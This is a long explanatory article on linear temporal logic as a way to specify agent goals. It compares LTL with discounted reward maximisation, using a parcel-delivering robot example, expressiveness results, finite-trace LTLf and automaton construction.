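# Linear temporal logic as a goal language for agents, compared with maximising a scalar reward

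## What do a temporal logic formula and a reward function each tell an agent?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, such as that something eventually happens, that something never happens, or that one thing stays true until another becomes true. Computer scientists first used it to check programs, but it can also express goals. A person can write a job for a machine as an LTL formula, and the machine then tries to act so that the formula is true.

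The more common way to give an artificial agent a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, mostly works this way. But rewards are hard to write by hand, and *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) attributes reinforcement learning researchers' interest in LTL to that difficulty.

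### The agent and its world

Both languages assume the same model of an agent. For example, a robot might move around an office floor divided into squares. At every step the world is in one *state*, in this case the square where the robot stands. The robot picks an *action* (up, down, left or right), and the world moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. The *transition probabilities* give, for each state and action, the chance of each next state. On dry floor, "left" might move the robot one square to the left with probability 1. On wet floor that probability might be 0.9, with a 0.1 chance of slipping onto some other square. These chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. An environment of this kind, together with a reward function, is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability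 of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, leave the reward function out of the definition and treat it as one possible objective among others, which makes comparison easier because the world stays the same and only the goal changes.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what has happened so far to the agent's next action, or to a probability for each action. Many policies depend only on the current state. Others need memory. For example, a robot in the hall should turn one way if it has already fetched a parcel and the other way if it hasn't, even though it is on the same square in both cases.

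An agent that follows a policy produces a *trajectory*, an infinite sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … of states and actions. The sequence is infinite by convention even when the task is short, so a robot that has finished stays put at every later step. Because each step can involve chance, one policy can produce many trajectories, some more probable than others.

### Adding up rewards

A *reward function* gives each step a number. In the ordinary case the number depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and the reward function is then *Markov*. The *return* of a trajectory is the total of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

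r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. Suppose that three steps bring rewards of −1, −1 and 10, and that nothing follows. With γ = 0.9 the return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

With γ = 0.5, the same three rewards come to −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1. Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 pursues only the next reward, and that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9, and to infinity when γ = 1.

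A policy can lead to many trajectories, so the agent maximises the *expected return*, which is the average return over all of them, weighted by their probabilities.

### The syntax and meaning of LTL

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic as a way to prove programs correct, including those, such as operating systems, that should never halt and so can't be judged by a final output. Researchers in planning and robotics later used the logic to write goals. The bibliography of *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) lists work on robot motion planning from temporal logic as early as 2010, and Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, point to 2017 planning research with LTL goals.

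A formula is built from *propositions*, statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the office". The designer supplies a labelling function, which lists the propositions that hold in each state. Whether a formula is true depends only on the resulting sequence of labels.

The grammar is short. Every proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are "not φ", "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ", and the four temporal forms Xφ (next), Fφ (eventually), Gφ (always) and φ U ψ (until). Truth is relative to a position in the trajectory, counting from 0. A proposition is true at position i if it holds in the state sᵢ, and "not", "and" and "or" have their ordinary meanings. The temporal operators work as follows:

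- Xφ is true at position i if φ is true at position i + 1.
- Fφ is true at position i if φ is true at some position j ≥ i.
- Gφ is true at position i if φ is true at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ is true at position i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0, and otherwise violates it. There is no third verdict.

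Strictly, X and U would be enough, because F and G can be defined from them. Fφ means the same as "true U φ", and Gφ means the same as "not F not φ", because φ always holds if it is never false. Unlike the English word "until", U requires the second event to happen, so "quiet until the bell" is false of a trajectory that stays quiet forever and has no bell.

The "≥" in these definitions means that the present counts as part of the future, so "eventually office" is already true if the robot is at the office now. Pnueli's paper already used this convention, though its logic had F and G but not X or U.

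Most of the language's power comes from nesting operators. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with three standard control exercises. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, which means the pole is always up. Driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is F G up, which means that from some position on, the pendulum is always up. Swapping the operators gives a different goal, G F up, which requires only that at every position the pendulum is up then or at some later time. A pendulum that keeps swinging through the top would satisfy G F up without ever coming to rest there.

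### A robot with a parcel

The example from here on is a robot that must collect a parcel, then reach the office, and never fall down the stairs:

F(parcel and F office) and G(not stairs)

The proposition "parcel" is true at the shelf where the robot picks up the parcel, "office" is true at the office, and "stairs" is true on the stairs. The task resembles the office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), where an agent must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on decorations.

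Suppose the robot starts in the hall, goes to the shelf, returns through the hall to the office, and stays there. We evaluate the formula from the innermost part outwards.

| | Position 0 (hall) | Position 1 (shelf) | Position 2 (hall) | Position 3 onwards (office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F office | true | true | true | true |
| parcel and F office | false | true | false | false |
| F(parcel and F office) | true | true | false | false |
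| G(not stairs) | true | true | true | true |

Both halves of the formula are true at position 0, so the trajectory satisfies it. The first half is false from position 2 onwards because there are no more pick-ups, but satisfaction depends only on whether the formula is true at position 0.

In another trajectory, the robot does the same up to position 3, but after delivering the parcel it returns to the hall at position 4 and falls down the stairs at position 5. The first half of the formula is still true at position 0, but the second half, G(not stairs), is false there, so the trajectory violates the formula. A fall ten thousand steps after the delivery would violate it just as much.

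Order matters too. A robot that visits the office, then goes to the shelf and stays there, satisfies the looser formula "F parcel and F office" because it has been to both places. It violates the nested formula because it is never at the office at or after the pick-up.

*Skill Machines* (2022) gives nearly the same formula for the coffee task, F(coffee and X F office) and G(not decoration). The extra X requires the office visit to come at least one step after the coffee. This matters only if the two places can coincide. For example, if someone had left the parcel in the office, the robot could satisfy the version without X in a single moment.

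### The same job as a reward function

A designer who wants this behaviour from a reward maximiser might give the robot a reward of 10 for entering the office with the parcel, and −1 for each other step before delivery, to discourage delay. A fall gives −20, whenever it happens, and ends the job. All other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Nothing in the formula corresponds to these numbers. The satisfying trajectory earns rewards of −1, −1 and 10, which give the return of 6.2 calculated earlier. On the trajectory with the late fall, the penalty arrives on the fifth step, where its weight is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, and the return is 6.2 − 13.1 = −6.9. So far, ranking the two trajectories by return gives the same order as ranking them by the formula.

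If the penalty for a fall is 5 instead of 20, however, the trajectory with the fall has a return of about 2.9, which is still below 6.2 but now counts as a decent outcome. Worse, a robot that walks the halls forever without finding the parcel collects −1 at every step, for a return of −10, while a robot that jumps down the stairs on its first move gets −5. Reducing the penalty from 20 to 5 therefore makes jumping better than walking for a robot that will never find the parcel, even if the designer did not intend this.

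Published versions of the office task set nearly the same job but reward partial success and delay differently. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, the agent gets 1 for delivering the coffee, and stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where the agent must fetch mail as well as coffee, gives 1 for each sub-goal along the way. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reward only at the end, and the reward falls with the number of steps taken: 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). With 1,000 steps allowed, the agent gets 0.91 for a delivery after 100 steps and 0.1 for one at the last permitted step.

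Toro Icarte and colleagues' version also differs from the parcel formula in when it stops applying. Their task ends at the delivery, so nothing that happens afterwards can affect the total, whereas G(not stairs) applies forever.

In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) consider a warehouse robot whose designer must decide when to give rewards, how large to make them relative to the penalties for collisions, and how finely to divide the feedback. They say reward design mixes up two problems, specifying what the agent should accomplish and choosing signals from which it can learn to do so. A penalty of 1 per step may be there because delay is bad, or only because the robot learns faster with it, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Jothimurugan and colleagues call the formula for their robot, "Eventually g and Always not o"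 (where g is the target and o is obstacles), more intuitive and precise.

A temporal logic formula seems to spare the designer from choosing numbers, but the designer must still decide when "stairs" is true, such as whether it is true when one wheel hangs over the top step. The labelling function records this decision, and a careless label can spoil a formula as thoroughly as a careless penalty can spoil a reward function. Leaving out numbers is also a choice, because the formula then treats a robot that falls and a robot that never finds the parcel as equal failures, though most building managers would not.

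A Markov reward function also can't take earlier events into account unless the state records them. If the state is only the robot's square, then the step from the hall into the office is the same with or without the parcel, and the function must give it the same reward in both cases. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives a small example. The agent starts one square to the right of the coffee machine and two squares above the office. If it moves left, right, down, down, it has fetched the coffee and receives a reward of 1. If it only moves down twice, it receives 0, even though its last move is the same.

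One remedy is to enlarge the state. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* does this by including in the agent's observations whether it is holding coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead attach a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that changes its internal state when the agent picks up the coffee and gives a reward for reaching the office only after that. The formula already expresses the order by nesting one F inside another, but an agent following it still has to remember whether it has the coffee. Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL goal in general depends on the past as well as on the current state.

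### Two objectives

The two kinds of agent can now stand side by side, each choosing a policy π in the same environment:

- The reward maximiser chooses π to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- The LTL agent chooses π to maximise the probability that the trajectory makes φ true.

Yang and colleagues put both objectives into one form, in which each objective assigns a number to every trajectory and the agent maximises the average of that number. For the reward maximiser, the number is the return, which builds up step by step, so high rewards at some steps can make up for low rewards at others. For the LTL agent, the number is 1 if the whole trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the probability of satisfying the formula, called the *satisfaction probability* of the formula under the policy. Individual steps have no score of their own, so picking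 up a parcel adds nothing to a robot's score, although it may raise the robot's chance of ending with a 1.

The difference can change what the robot does. Suppose there are two routes for finishing the job. The short route takes three steps, but the last passes the top of the stairs, where the robot falls with probability 0.05. The detour takes five steps and has no risk of falling. On either route, the robot stays in the office after delivery.

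The LTL agent takes the detour because it satisfies the formula with probability 1, compared with 0.95 on the short way. With the numbers chosen above, the reward maximiser gets 6.2 on the short way if all goes well and −1 − 0.9 − 16.2 = −18.1 if it falls, so its expected return is 0.95 × 6.2 + 0.05 × (−18.1) ≈ 5.0. It takes the short way, since the detour's four steps at −1 followed by the 10 give a discounted return of only about 3.1.

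A designer who dislikes this can raise the penalty for a fall, which is 20 here. The reward maximiser switches to the detour once the penalty exceeds about 66, but that figure holds only for these two routes, this risk and this discount factor. A longer detour would require a larger penalty. The LTL agent needs no such adjustment, but its designer couldn't make one either. It would take the detour even if the detour were five thousand steps long or the risk on the short route were one in a million.

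## Which goals can linear temporal logic express, and which can it not?

The parcel formula, F(parcel and F office) and G(not stairs), joins two goals that differ in what someone watching the robot can confirm. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, the observer knows that the first half is true, whatever happens next. A single fall proves the second half false, but the observer can never confirm that it is true, because the robot may still fall. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) uses differences of this kind to classify everything that LTL can express.

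### Six classes of goal

Their scheme starts from a test on the beginning of a trajectory, that is, on its first few steps, however many those are. "No stairs so far" is one such test, and "the robot has been to the office" is another. A goal then specifies how many beginnings of the trajectory must pass:

- *safety*: every beginning passes;
- *guarantee*: at least one beginning passes;
- *recurrence*: infinitely many beginnings pass;
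- *persistence*: every beginning passes from some length onwards.

Two more classes come from combining these with "and" and "or". *Obligation* goals combine safety and guarantee goals, and *reactivity* goals combine recurrence and persistence goals.

| Class | Typical formula | Everyday goal | What a finite beginning can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | Never be on the stairs | Failure only |
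| Guarantee | F p | Visit the office at least once | Success only |
| Obligation | G p or F q | Keep the door shut, or else sound the alarm at some point | Depends on the combination |
| Recurrence | G F p | Keep coming back to the charger | Neither |
| Persistence | F G p | Eventually settle in the office for good | Neither |
| Reactivity | G F p or F G q | Keep delivering forever, unless requests eventually stop | Neither |

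The parcel job is an obligation and has the same form as F a and G b, the example Yang and colleagues give for this class. A fall shows that the goal has failed, but no finite run can show that it has been met. The door-and-alarm goal in the table can be confirmed by the alarm but never refuted by a finite run.

No finite period of observation can confirm or rule out that an agent will meet a recurrence or persistence goal. A robot that has returned to the charger a thousand times may never go back, and one that has stayed away for a thousand steps may later start visiting it regularly.

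The classes overlap. "Visit the office at least once" is also a recurrence goal, because once one beginning of the trajectory contains an office visit, all of the infinitely many longer ones do too. Manna and Pnueli use arguments like this to show that recurrence and persistence each contain all of the safety, guarantee and obligation goals. The obligations are exactly the goals that belong to both. Reactivity contains all the other classes. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas of the form "G F p or F G q", where p and q may refer to the past, so nesting operators more deeply never produces a goal outside these six classes. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) describes a related result by Chang, Manna and Pnueli that gives each class a matching syntactic form.

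The lowest class contains the goals that are both safety and guarantee goals, such as X X office ("be at the office two steps from now"). These are called *finitary* formulas, and a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether they are satisfied.

### Duties, order and avoidance

Many everyday goals are conditional. The usual shorthand is an arrow, with φ → ψ meaning "not φ, or ψ". "Whenever someone asks, eventually deliver" then becomes

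G(request → F deliver).

This is a recurrence goal, because it amounts to requiring infinitely many moments at which no request is outstanding. It doesn't match deliveries to requests one by one, so a single delivery can answer ten earlier requests. It also allows deliveries nobody requested.

Manna and Pnueli show how small changes to such a formula give requirements of different strengths. Without the outer G, request → F deliver covers only a request at step 0, and is a guarantee goal. The formula F request → F(request and F deliver) requires at least one delivery if there is ever a request, and is an obligation. The reactivity version, G F request → G F deliver, requires endless deliveries only if the requests are endless, so a robot may ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli warn against reading this as an instruction to wait and see whether the requests go on forever.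 No robot could find that out, so any sensible implementation has to try to answer every request.

Order and avoidance both use U. "Stay out of the server room until you have a badge" is

(not server room) U badge,

and "don't enter the office before you have the parcel" has the same form. Since U requires its second event to happen, the formula also obliges the robot to get a badge at some point. A designer who doesn't want that can add an alternative:

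((not server room) U badge) or G(not server room).

Now a robot that never gets a badge satisfies the goal as long as it stays out. The longer formula is a safety goal because the robot can violate it only by entering without having had a badge, which an observer would see at once.

### Safety and liveness

A designer who writes only safety goals can get a robot that does nothing. Manna and Pnueli give the example of two programs that must never both be in their critical sections (code that only one program may run at a time). If neither program ever enters its critical section, the requirement holds, but the system is useless. Similarly, a robot that never leaves the hall satisfies G(not stairs).

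A *liveness* requirement is missing. Informally, safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. Formally, a goal is a safety goal if every trajectory that violates it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trajectory that satisfies it. A goal is a liveness goal if every finite beginning can be continued into a trajectory that satisfies it.

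*Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proved that every property of trajectories is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. A property here is any set of trajectories, including sets that no LTL formula describes.

Manna and Pnueli's paper proves that any goal P can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. A beginning of a trajectory is *hopeless* if no continuation of it satisfies P. The safety part requires that no beginning is hopeless, and the liveness part requires that either P holds or some beginning is hopeless. A trajectory that meets both parts must therefore satisfy P. Conversely, a trajectory that satisfies P has no hopeless beginning, so it meets both parts. The second part is a liveness property because any beginning can be continued to meet it. A hopeless beginning already meets it, and any other beginning has a continuation that satisfies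 P.

The safety part of the badge formula with U is "no entry before the badge", and we can take "eventually a badge" as the liveness part. The two halves of the parcel job's formula are already a liveness part and a safety part.

Liveness goals occur in several of the six classes, sometimes alongside goals that are not liveness goals. F p, G F p and F G p are all liveness goals when p is a single proposition. The badge formula with U is a guarantee goal but not a liveness goal, because entering the server room too early makes it impossible to satisfy from then on.

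These definitions count every logically possible continuation, including ones the robot may be unable to bring about. Suppose the robot is locked out of the room with the shelf before it has picked up the parcel. F parcel is still a liveness goal, because the labels so far could logically be followed by a pick-up, but this robot can no longer achieve it.

### What people write in practice

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) looked at which specifications people use, something a theorem about all formulas doesn't show. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including communication protocols, avionics, operating systems and databases. Of these, 511 (92%) matched a pattern in a catalogue of eight.

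Three patterns made up most of the sample. *Response* (one event must always be followed by another) accounted for 245 specifications, *universality* (something always holds) for 119, and *absence* (something never happens) for 85. Plain *existence* (something must happen at some point) accounted for only 26.

About four-fifths of the specifications applied to the whole execution of the system, including 241 of the response specifications. In Manna and Pnueli's scheme, the basic formula for a response specification with this scope is a recurrence goal. So no finite observation can show whether a system meets the most common requirement in the survey.

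The 92% is somewhat generous. Dwyer and colleagues counted variants of their patterns as matches, along with about ten specifications that contained clear errors but whose intended meaning was obvious. They, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications, although the same three patterns were also the most common, in the same order, among the other 251. The sample includes only requirements that people had managed to write in a formal language, sometimes one other than LTL, so it was unlikely to include requirements that no such language could express. The requirements were also for software and hardware, and goals for robots, where "get to the office" is a typical task, might well include more existence formulas.

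Some goals that LTL can express are hard to write in it. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. Their LTL formula for this has five nested "until" operators.

*Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the temporal logic software library Spot, sorts 55 formula templates from an earlier version of the catalogue. It classes 37 as safety and 12 as recurrence, with the other six spread over the remaining classes. Safety has a larger share here than in the survey because each template counts once, however often people use it. Many of the templates also apply only until some closing event, and any failure is evident by then.

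### The exact limit

First-order logic over ordered time gives a precise way to describe what LTL can express. Its formulas use only "p holds at time x", "x is earlier than y", "and", "or", "not", "for every time x" and "there is a time x". In this logic, "whenever asked, eventually deliver" becomes "for every time x, if there is a request at x, then there is a time y, at x or later, with a delivery at y".

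Translating LTL into this language is easy. Kumar's *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic* gives a rule for each operator. For example, φ U ψ at time x becomes "ψ holds at some time y, at or after x, and φ holds at every time z from x up to but not including y". Three time variables are enough for any formula, because the translation can reuse them.

The opposite direction is much harder to prove. Hans Kamp showed in his 1968 doctoral thesis that a temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart "since" can express everything that this first-order language can. In 1980, Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi gave a version of the result for a logic with only future operators, like the one used here. So LTL and first-order logic over time can express exactly the same goals, provided the goals are judged from the start of a trajectory.

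Linear temporal logic is more convenient than the first-order language. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, points out that checking whether at least one sequence satisfies a temporal formula takes memory that grows at most polynomially with the formula's length. For the first-order language, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the work.

### Every second step

Temporal logic cannot express the simple property that p holds at every even step. Wolper gave this counterexample in objecting to the name "expressively complete", which researchers had given temporal logic because of Kamp's theorem.

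Suppose a robot must check in with a control desk at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may also check in at odd steps if it likes. The obvious attempt is

p and G(p → X X p),

where p means "the robot checks in". But this is too strict. If the robot makes one voluntary call at step 1, the formula obliges it to call at steps 3, 5, 7 and every odd step after that.

Strict alternation, on the other hand, is easy to write:

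p and G(p → X not p) and G(not p → X p).

Consider a goal that requires the robot to check in at every even step and never at an odd one. LTL can express this goal because whether p (the robot checks in) holds now determines whether it must hold at the next step. It cannot express the weaker even-step goal, which also allows check-ins at odd steps, because a check-in could then be either required or voluntary, and the labels don't show which.

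Wolper proves that no formula of linear temporal logic expresses the even-step goal, which requires p to hold at every even step. Let Tᵢ be the trajectory on which p holds at every step except step i. The goal is true of Tᵢ if i is odd and false if i is even. Wolper shows that a formula containing n "next" operators has the same truth value on all Tᵢ with i greater than n. A formula with three nexts, for example, has the same truth value on T₄ and T₅. The goal is false of T₄ and true of T₅, so no formula with three nexts expresses it. The same argument works for every other n.

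To see why the claim about n holds, notice that removing the first step of Tᵢ leaves Tᵢ₋₁. We can then build up formulas one operator at a time:

- The proposition p is true at the start of every Tᵢ with i above 0. "And", "or" and "not" can't create a difference where there was none.
- Xφ is true of Tᵢ exactly when φ is true of Tᵢ₋₁. This moves the trajectory down by one, but φ also has one next fewer, so Tᵢ₋₁ is still in the range where φ has a constant truth value.
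- φ U ψ is true of Tᵢ if ψ is true of Tᵢ, or if φ is true of Tᵢ and φ U ψ is true of Tᵢ₋₁. As long as i is above n, the answers for φ and ψ don't change. If ψ is true there, the until formula is true. If both are false, it is false. If only φ is true, the question passes down step by step to Tₙ, and every Tᵢ gets the answer found there.

F and G need no separate treatment because they are definable from U.

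LTL cannot express the goal "p is true at every even step" using p alone, although a machine with two memory states, "even" and "odd", could check it. Wolper extended temporal logic with operators that work like simple grammars. These can express the goal without moving the satisfiability problem into a harder complexity class. A designer can also stay within LTL by adding a clock to the world. If the labelling function makes a proposition "tick" true at even steps, the goal is G(tick → p).

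### Deadlines

"Eventually" has no time limit. To ask for a delivery within three steps, a designer has to nest three nexts:

deliver or X(deliver or X(deliver or X deliver)).

If each step lasts a second, expressing a one-hour deadline takes 3,600 next operators. Wolper's theorem implies that using the other operators can't reduce this number. Let p mean that no delivery happens at the current step, and let Tₖ be the sequence in which p fails only at step k. Then "delivery by step k" is true of Tₖ and false of Tₖ₊₁, but any formula with fewer than k next operators has the same truth value on both, so it can't express the deadline.

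Metric temporal logic attaches time bounds to the operators, so that F≤3600 deliver means "a delivery within 3,600 steps". Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey describe it in *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* as one of the two classical timed extensions of LTL. When time moves in whole steps, the bounds make formulas much shorter, but LTL can already express the same goals.

Adding a deadline also changes a goal's class. "Whenever asked, eventually deliver" is a recurrence goal, which a robot can still meet however long it has delayed. "Whenever asked, deliver within three steps" is a safety goal, because a robot that has not delivered by the third step has violated it, whatever it does later.

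### Goals that need something other than LTL

Some amounts can enter a formula through the labels. "The battery is below 20%" is a perfectly good proposition. LTL can also count up to a fixed limit. "Drop at most two parcels" is

G(drop → X G(drop → X G(not drop))),

and a limit of a hundred would need a hundred layers. But it can't compare totals that have no upper limit, as in "make as many deliveries to the east wing as to the west wing". For every LTL formula there is a finite machine that checks it, and a finite machine has a fixed number of memory states. If the robot can make enough deliveries to the west wing, two different totals must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose that these totals are 40 and 55. If the robot now makes 40 deliveries to the east wing and then stops, the machine must give the same verdict in both cases, although the goal is met in only one. A goal about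 long-run averages, such as one delivery every ten steps on average, is out of reach too.

Linear temporal logic cannot express degrees of success, because a formula is either true or false. A robot that delivers nine parcels out of ten fails the goal "deliver all ten", as does a robot that delivers none. Researchers have developed separate languages, graded and discounted temporal logics, that give intermediate values.

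LTL also can't express a limit on risk, because a formula is true or false of a single trajectory, while probability depends on the policy and its environment. On any one trajectory the robot either falls or doesn't, so "fall with probability below 0.01" is neither true nor false of it. An LTL agent maximises the probability of satisfying its formula, but the formula itself can't set an acceptable level of risk. Probabilistic temporal logics such as PCTL can express such a limit.

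Linear temporal logic also cannot express goals that compare trajectories. Suppose a security robot should take different routes on two consecutive nights, and each night is a separate trajectory. Either route is fine by itself, but a formula that accepts both routes will also accept the same route twice, because it applies to each night separately.

LTL can't express the goal "it always remains possible to return to base". The formula G F base requires the robot to keep returning to base, whereas this goal requires only that the robot always be able to return, even if it never does.

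Two small worlds show that no LTL formula can express the property that returning to base is always possible. In the open world, the robot stands in the hall and at each step can either stay there or walk to the base and back. In the closed world, it can only stay in the hall. Returning is always possible in the open world and never possible in the closed one. Suppose an LTL formula expressed this property. It would have to be true of every trajectory in the open world, including the one where the robot stays in the hall forever. That is the only trajectory in the closed world, so the formula would also hold there, even though returning is impossible.

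The goal that a robot can always return to its base needs *branching time*, where a formula can refer to the different futures that are possible from a given moment. In computation tree logic (CTL), the goal is AG EF base: on all paths (A), at every moment (G), there is a path (E) on which the robot eventually (F) reaches the base. CTL can't express every LTL goal, however, since no CTL formula expresses F G p.

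As with the clock, a designer could work around this by adding a proposition to the labels. If "base reachable" is true in exactly those states from which some sequence of actions can lead back to base, then G(base reachable) expresses the goal. But the designer, or a program, must first work out which states those are, and that requires knowledge of the environment that isn't in the formula.

### When episodes end

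Everything so far assumes that trajectories are infinite, but many tasks end, and learning agents usually train in episodes of limited length. De Giacomo and Vardi introduced LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, for such cases in 2013. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the current definition, which keeps the grammar of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite sequences.

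G p now means that p holds at every step through the last, and F p means that p holds at some step up to and including the last. The last step has no next step, so Xφ ("next φ") is false there whatever φ is. LTLf therefore also has a *weak next*, which is true if φ holds at the next step or if there is no next step. For example, a robot that picks up a parcel at the last step breaks the rule "after every pick-up, beep at the next step" if the rule uses the ordinary next, but not if it uses the weak next.

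On finite sequences, the distinction between recurrence (G F p) and persistence (F G p) disappears, because both formulas mean "p holds at the last step". G F p requires that at every step, p holds then or later. Nothing comes after the last step, so p must hold there, and that also satisfies the requirement at every earlier step. F G p requires that p hold from some step through the end. This is true exactly when p holds at the last step, since the stretch may be one step long.

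Evaluating a formula over finite trajectories, as LTLf does, can badly change the goal it expresses. Suppose a designer writes G F charger so that a robot will keep returning to its charger, then trains the robot in episodes of 1,000 steps. Under LTLf, the formula requires only that the robot be at the charger at the last step. Extending the trajectory to infinity by having the robot stay put after the last step doesn't fix this, because G F charger and F G charger are then both true exactly when the robot stopped at the charger.

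The advantage of LTLf is that every formula is either true or false when the episode ends. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) states that for every LTLf formula there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. The automaton reads the episode once, and its final state shows whether the episode satisfies the formula.

The gap that Wolper found remains when episodes are finite. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) notes that LTLf can't express the even-step goal either. LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can over finite sequences. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) notes that this is strictly less than what regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, can express. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes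 a remedy, LDLf, which builds regular expressions into the logic. With LDLf, a designer can ask the robot to check in at every second step of an episode and leave it free to check in at the others.

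## How does an agent turn a temporal logic goal into behaviour?

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trajectory, but an agent has to choose its next action now. Usually, a program first translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the trajectory's labels step by step and keeps track of what still affects whether the formula is true. The agent runs this automaton alongside its environment and looks for the policy that maximises the probability that the automaton accepts the trajectory.

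### From formula to automaton

The parcel formula, F(parcel and F office) and G(not stairs), needs an automaton with four states: "searching", "carrying", "delivered" and "fallen". It starts in "searching". At each step it reads the label of the robot's square and moves to the state shown in this table:

| Current state | Reads "parcel" | Reads "office" | Reads "stairs" | Reads none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
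| Searching | Carrying | Searching | Fallen | Searching |
| Carrying | Carrying | Delivered | Fallen | Carrying |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Fallen | Delivered |
| Fallen | Fallen | Fallen | Fallen | Fallen |

The table assumes that no square has two labels. If the shelf stood in the office, its square would be labelled both "parcel" and "office", and the automaton would move straight from "searching" to "delivered".

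When the robot goes from the hall to the shelf, back through the hall and into the office, the automaton passes through "searching", "carrying", "carrying" and "delivered". If the robot visits the office before the pick-up, the automaton stays in "searching", so the table enforces the order that the formula expresses by nesting one F inside another.

An ordinary finite automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state, but an infinite trajectory has no end. A *Büchi automaton* instead accepts a trajectory if it visits at least one accepting state infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is "delivered". If the robot delivers the parcel and falls ten thousand steps later, the automaton rejects the trajectory because it has visited "delivered" only finitely many times.

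Two states are enough for G F base ("keep coming back to the base"): "at base", which is accepting, and "away". But no Büchi automaton whose moves are fully determined by the labels can recognise F G office ("eventually settle in the office for good"). Suppose one could. If the robot stays in the office, the automaton must at some point reach an accepting state. If the robot then steps outside once and goes back to stay, the goal still holds, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. If the robot keeps stepping outside and going back after each accepting visit, the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often and accepts, although the robot never settles.

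A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* solves this by allowing a guess. For F G office, it stays in the state "not settled" until it jumps, without reading a label, to the accepting state "settled". From there, one step outside the office leads to a dead state. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) makes the jump an extra action for the agent, so a robot that takes it in effect commits to staying in the office from then on. If it commits too early, it fails even if it settles later. Allowing guesses could in principle lower an agent's best possible chance of meeting the goal, because the agent must guess without knowing how chance events will turn out. According to *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), some limit-deterministic automata have this defect, but those that the standard translations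 produce do not.

### The size of the automaton

Four states are few, but in the worst case the size of a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Suppose parcels pass a scanner, each with a tag of n binary digits. After a start signal, the scanner reads a tag one digit per step. Later, someone requests a parcel by giving its tag, also one digit per step. The goal is that the requested tag matches one that has passed. A formula can express this by requiring that, for some start signal, the digit i steps later equals the digit i steps after the request, for every i from 1 to n. The formula's length grows roughly with n².

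A deterministic automaton must have stored which tags have passed by the time the request comes. If each tag has n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ possible tags and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets of tags. Any two of these sets must leave the automaton in different states, because some tag is in only one of them, and if that tag is requested, the automaton must accept in one case and reject in the other. The automaton therefore needs at least 256 states for three-digit tags and more than four billion for five-digit tags.

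An automaton that could guess would need far fewer states, because it could pick out the right parcel at its start signal and store only that parcel's tag. But the right guess depends on what someone else will request later, so an agent in the middle of the task can't make it reliably.

### Two routes to the shelf

The agent next combines the automaton with its environment. A state of the combined system, the *product*, is a pair of the robot's square and the automaton's state, such as (hall, carrying). A floor with 100 squares gives at most 400 pairs. When the robot acts, its square changes with the same probabilities as before, and the label determines the automaton's move. Jackermeier and Abate's agent updates the automaton's state as it acts, rather than building a table of all the pairs.

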